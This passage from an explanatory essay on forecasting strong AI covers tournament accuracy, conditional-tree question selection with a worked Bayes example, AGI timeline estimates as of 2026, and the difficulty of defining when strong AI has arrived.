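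Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would soon have answers, such as the weather, oil prices and the number of Covid-19 cases at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win money for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both beat the third. On a measure that took account of people's stated uncertainty, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. The method can therefore motivate people about as well as prizes for accuracy, at least when the panel is good.

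In another study, two separate teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many American lives various Covid-19 policies would save. Their rankings of the policies were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The forecasters had used the same published models and news, so agreement between the teams did not rule out an error they all shared.

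Forecasters of strong AI read the same papers and follow the same companies, so two groups of them may agree because they have made the same mistake. When they disagree, as the specialists and superforecasters did, reciprocal scoring can't show which group is right.

### How the forecasts had fared by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four questions were about how well AI would do on demanding tests. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

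| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

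The four results are not independent, because general progress in language models affected all of them. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, and the results would be about 65 times as likely on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. The evidence is much weaker than that, and perhaps closer to the ratio for a single question, which is between 2 and 4.

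The specialists' advantage also disappeared over the full set of questions, where the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The mistakes about AI therefore didn't come from a general habit of underestimating technology.

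Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. These rules do well when things change slowly, as many did in the tournament, but they give much less guidance about an event that has never happened.

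The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on the risks by 2100. Good short-term forecasters included both optimists and pessimists about AI, so choosing the best of them would not settle the disagreement.

### Choosing questions that would change people's minds

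Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that would help people forecast the distant future. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding them. A conditional tree is a small belief network that links early events to a final question, in this study whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability for the final question, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability substantially. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much each answer would change their minds.

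A useful question needs more than a dramatic possible answer. If an event would completely change someone's mind but almost certainly won't happen, asking about it will probably teach them nothing. Here is an example about strong AI, with invented numbers. Let S be the claim that strong AI will arrive by 2040, and suppose someone gives it a credence of 0.4. Let E be the event that, in a published trial by the end of 2028, AI agents learn an unfamiliar office job over six months as well as human recruits do. They think E has a probability of 0.6 if S is true and 0.1 if it is false. The overall probability of E is then

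P(E) = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.3

and if the agents succeed, Bayes' rule gives

P(S|E) = (0.6 × 0.4) / 0.3 = 0.8

If they don't, the credence falls to (0.4 × 0.4) / 0.7, or about 0.23. The average size of the change is

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.17 ≈ 0.24

Asking whether an AI will again reach the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2027 is much less informative. If the probability of a "yes" is 0.99 when S is true and 0.97 when S is false, a "yes" raises the credence only from 0.4 to 0.405, and the average change is about 0.01. The question about office work changes the credence about 25 times as much on average.

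McCaslin and colleagues used a similar measure to compare some of their questions with popular ones from two forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative. The best question they compared would still remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. It asked whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and the response would be ineffective.

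These results come from only eight people, who spent a minute or less on each forecast. The results also depend on people knowing how they would react to news they haven't received. The researchers plan to check this as answers arrive in 2030.

Some disagreements are too large for one early question to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find early questions that could settle a disagreement between two groups, one of which put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%. To move a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%, evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Few events before 2030 could provide such evidence, other than a disaster caused by AI.

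### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The main published forecasts use different targets and come from different times.

| Forecast | Target | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Prediction markets and compute-based models, early 2026 | Various definitions of AGI | 2030s |
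| Metaculus, a forecasting website, 2025 | Sets of specific tests, some of which include robotics | About 2030 |
| Some leaders of AI companies, early 2026 | AGI | 2027 to 2030 |

Sarma and colleagues report all of these figures. The most recent large survey they could cite in early 2026 was from 2023, so the researchers' forecasts, which give late dates, are also the oldest. More recent forecasts mostly have central dates between the late 2020s and the late 2030s. Even these were made before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which surprised many experts.

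Company leaders know about systems they haven't released, but predicting that AGI will arrive soon also helps them attract money and staff. Forecasters without that incentive have also moved their predictions much earlier. On Metaculus, the expected wait for some versions of AGI fell from 50 years to about five.

Sarma and colleagues find the shift towards earlier dates more convincing because it appears in surveys, markets and models alike. This agreement is some evidence, but people who answer surveys, trade on markets and build models all see the same news and read one another's work. As with the Covid-19 teams, their agreement could reflect a shared mistake.

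The direction of the revisions also suggests that forecasters reacted too slowly in the past. In the example with Bayes' rule, the two possible new credences, 0.8 and 0.23, average to the original 0.4 when weighted by their probabilities. A good forecaster should therefore not expect to revise a probability in one particular direction. One large revision may just reflect surprising news, but if forecasts keep moving the same way, forecasters probably gave too little weight to the news they already had. The next revision need not be towards an earlier date, because forecasters may since have corrected this error or overcorrected.

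### Deciding whether strong AI has arrived

Forecasters can learn from their mistakes only if they agree on what happened. One of the tournament's questions was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The question will have a clear answer, but the answer will depend on what Bostrom means by AGI and whether he chooses to say that it exists.

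A detailed definition reduces the need for a judge. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have said what they meant by "most" professions, and one expert told them he didn't know what a "typical human" was. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey, was more exact. It asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks were those in O*NET, a database of American occupations. This definition fixes the tasks and the standard, but somebody would still have to test machines on thousands of tasks and compare them with workers from 2019.

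A precise test can also be too narrow or too broad to identify strong AI. Everyone could agree when an AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, but that didn't make it strong AI. A machine that matched people at every cognitive task could still fail a test that includes robotics because its hands were clumsy.

Different definitions of strong AI can make forecasters seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose two forecasters agree on a 70% chance that AI will pass a broad set of written and computer-based tests by 2035, and a 30% chance that it will be able to learn any office job by then. If one defines strong AI by the tests and the other by the jobs, they will publish forecasts of 70% and 30%. In 2035, both might also be able to claim that they were right.

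Sarma and colleagues find that differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Asking forecasters for separate odds on several published tests would at least show which disagreements are about the future and which are about definitions, and produce more forecasts that people could check before 2040.
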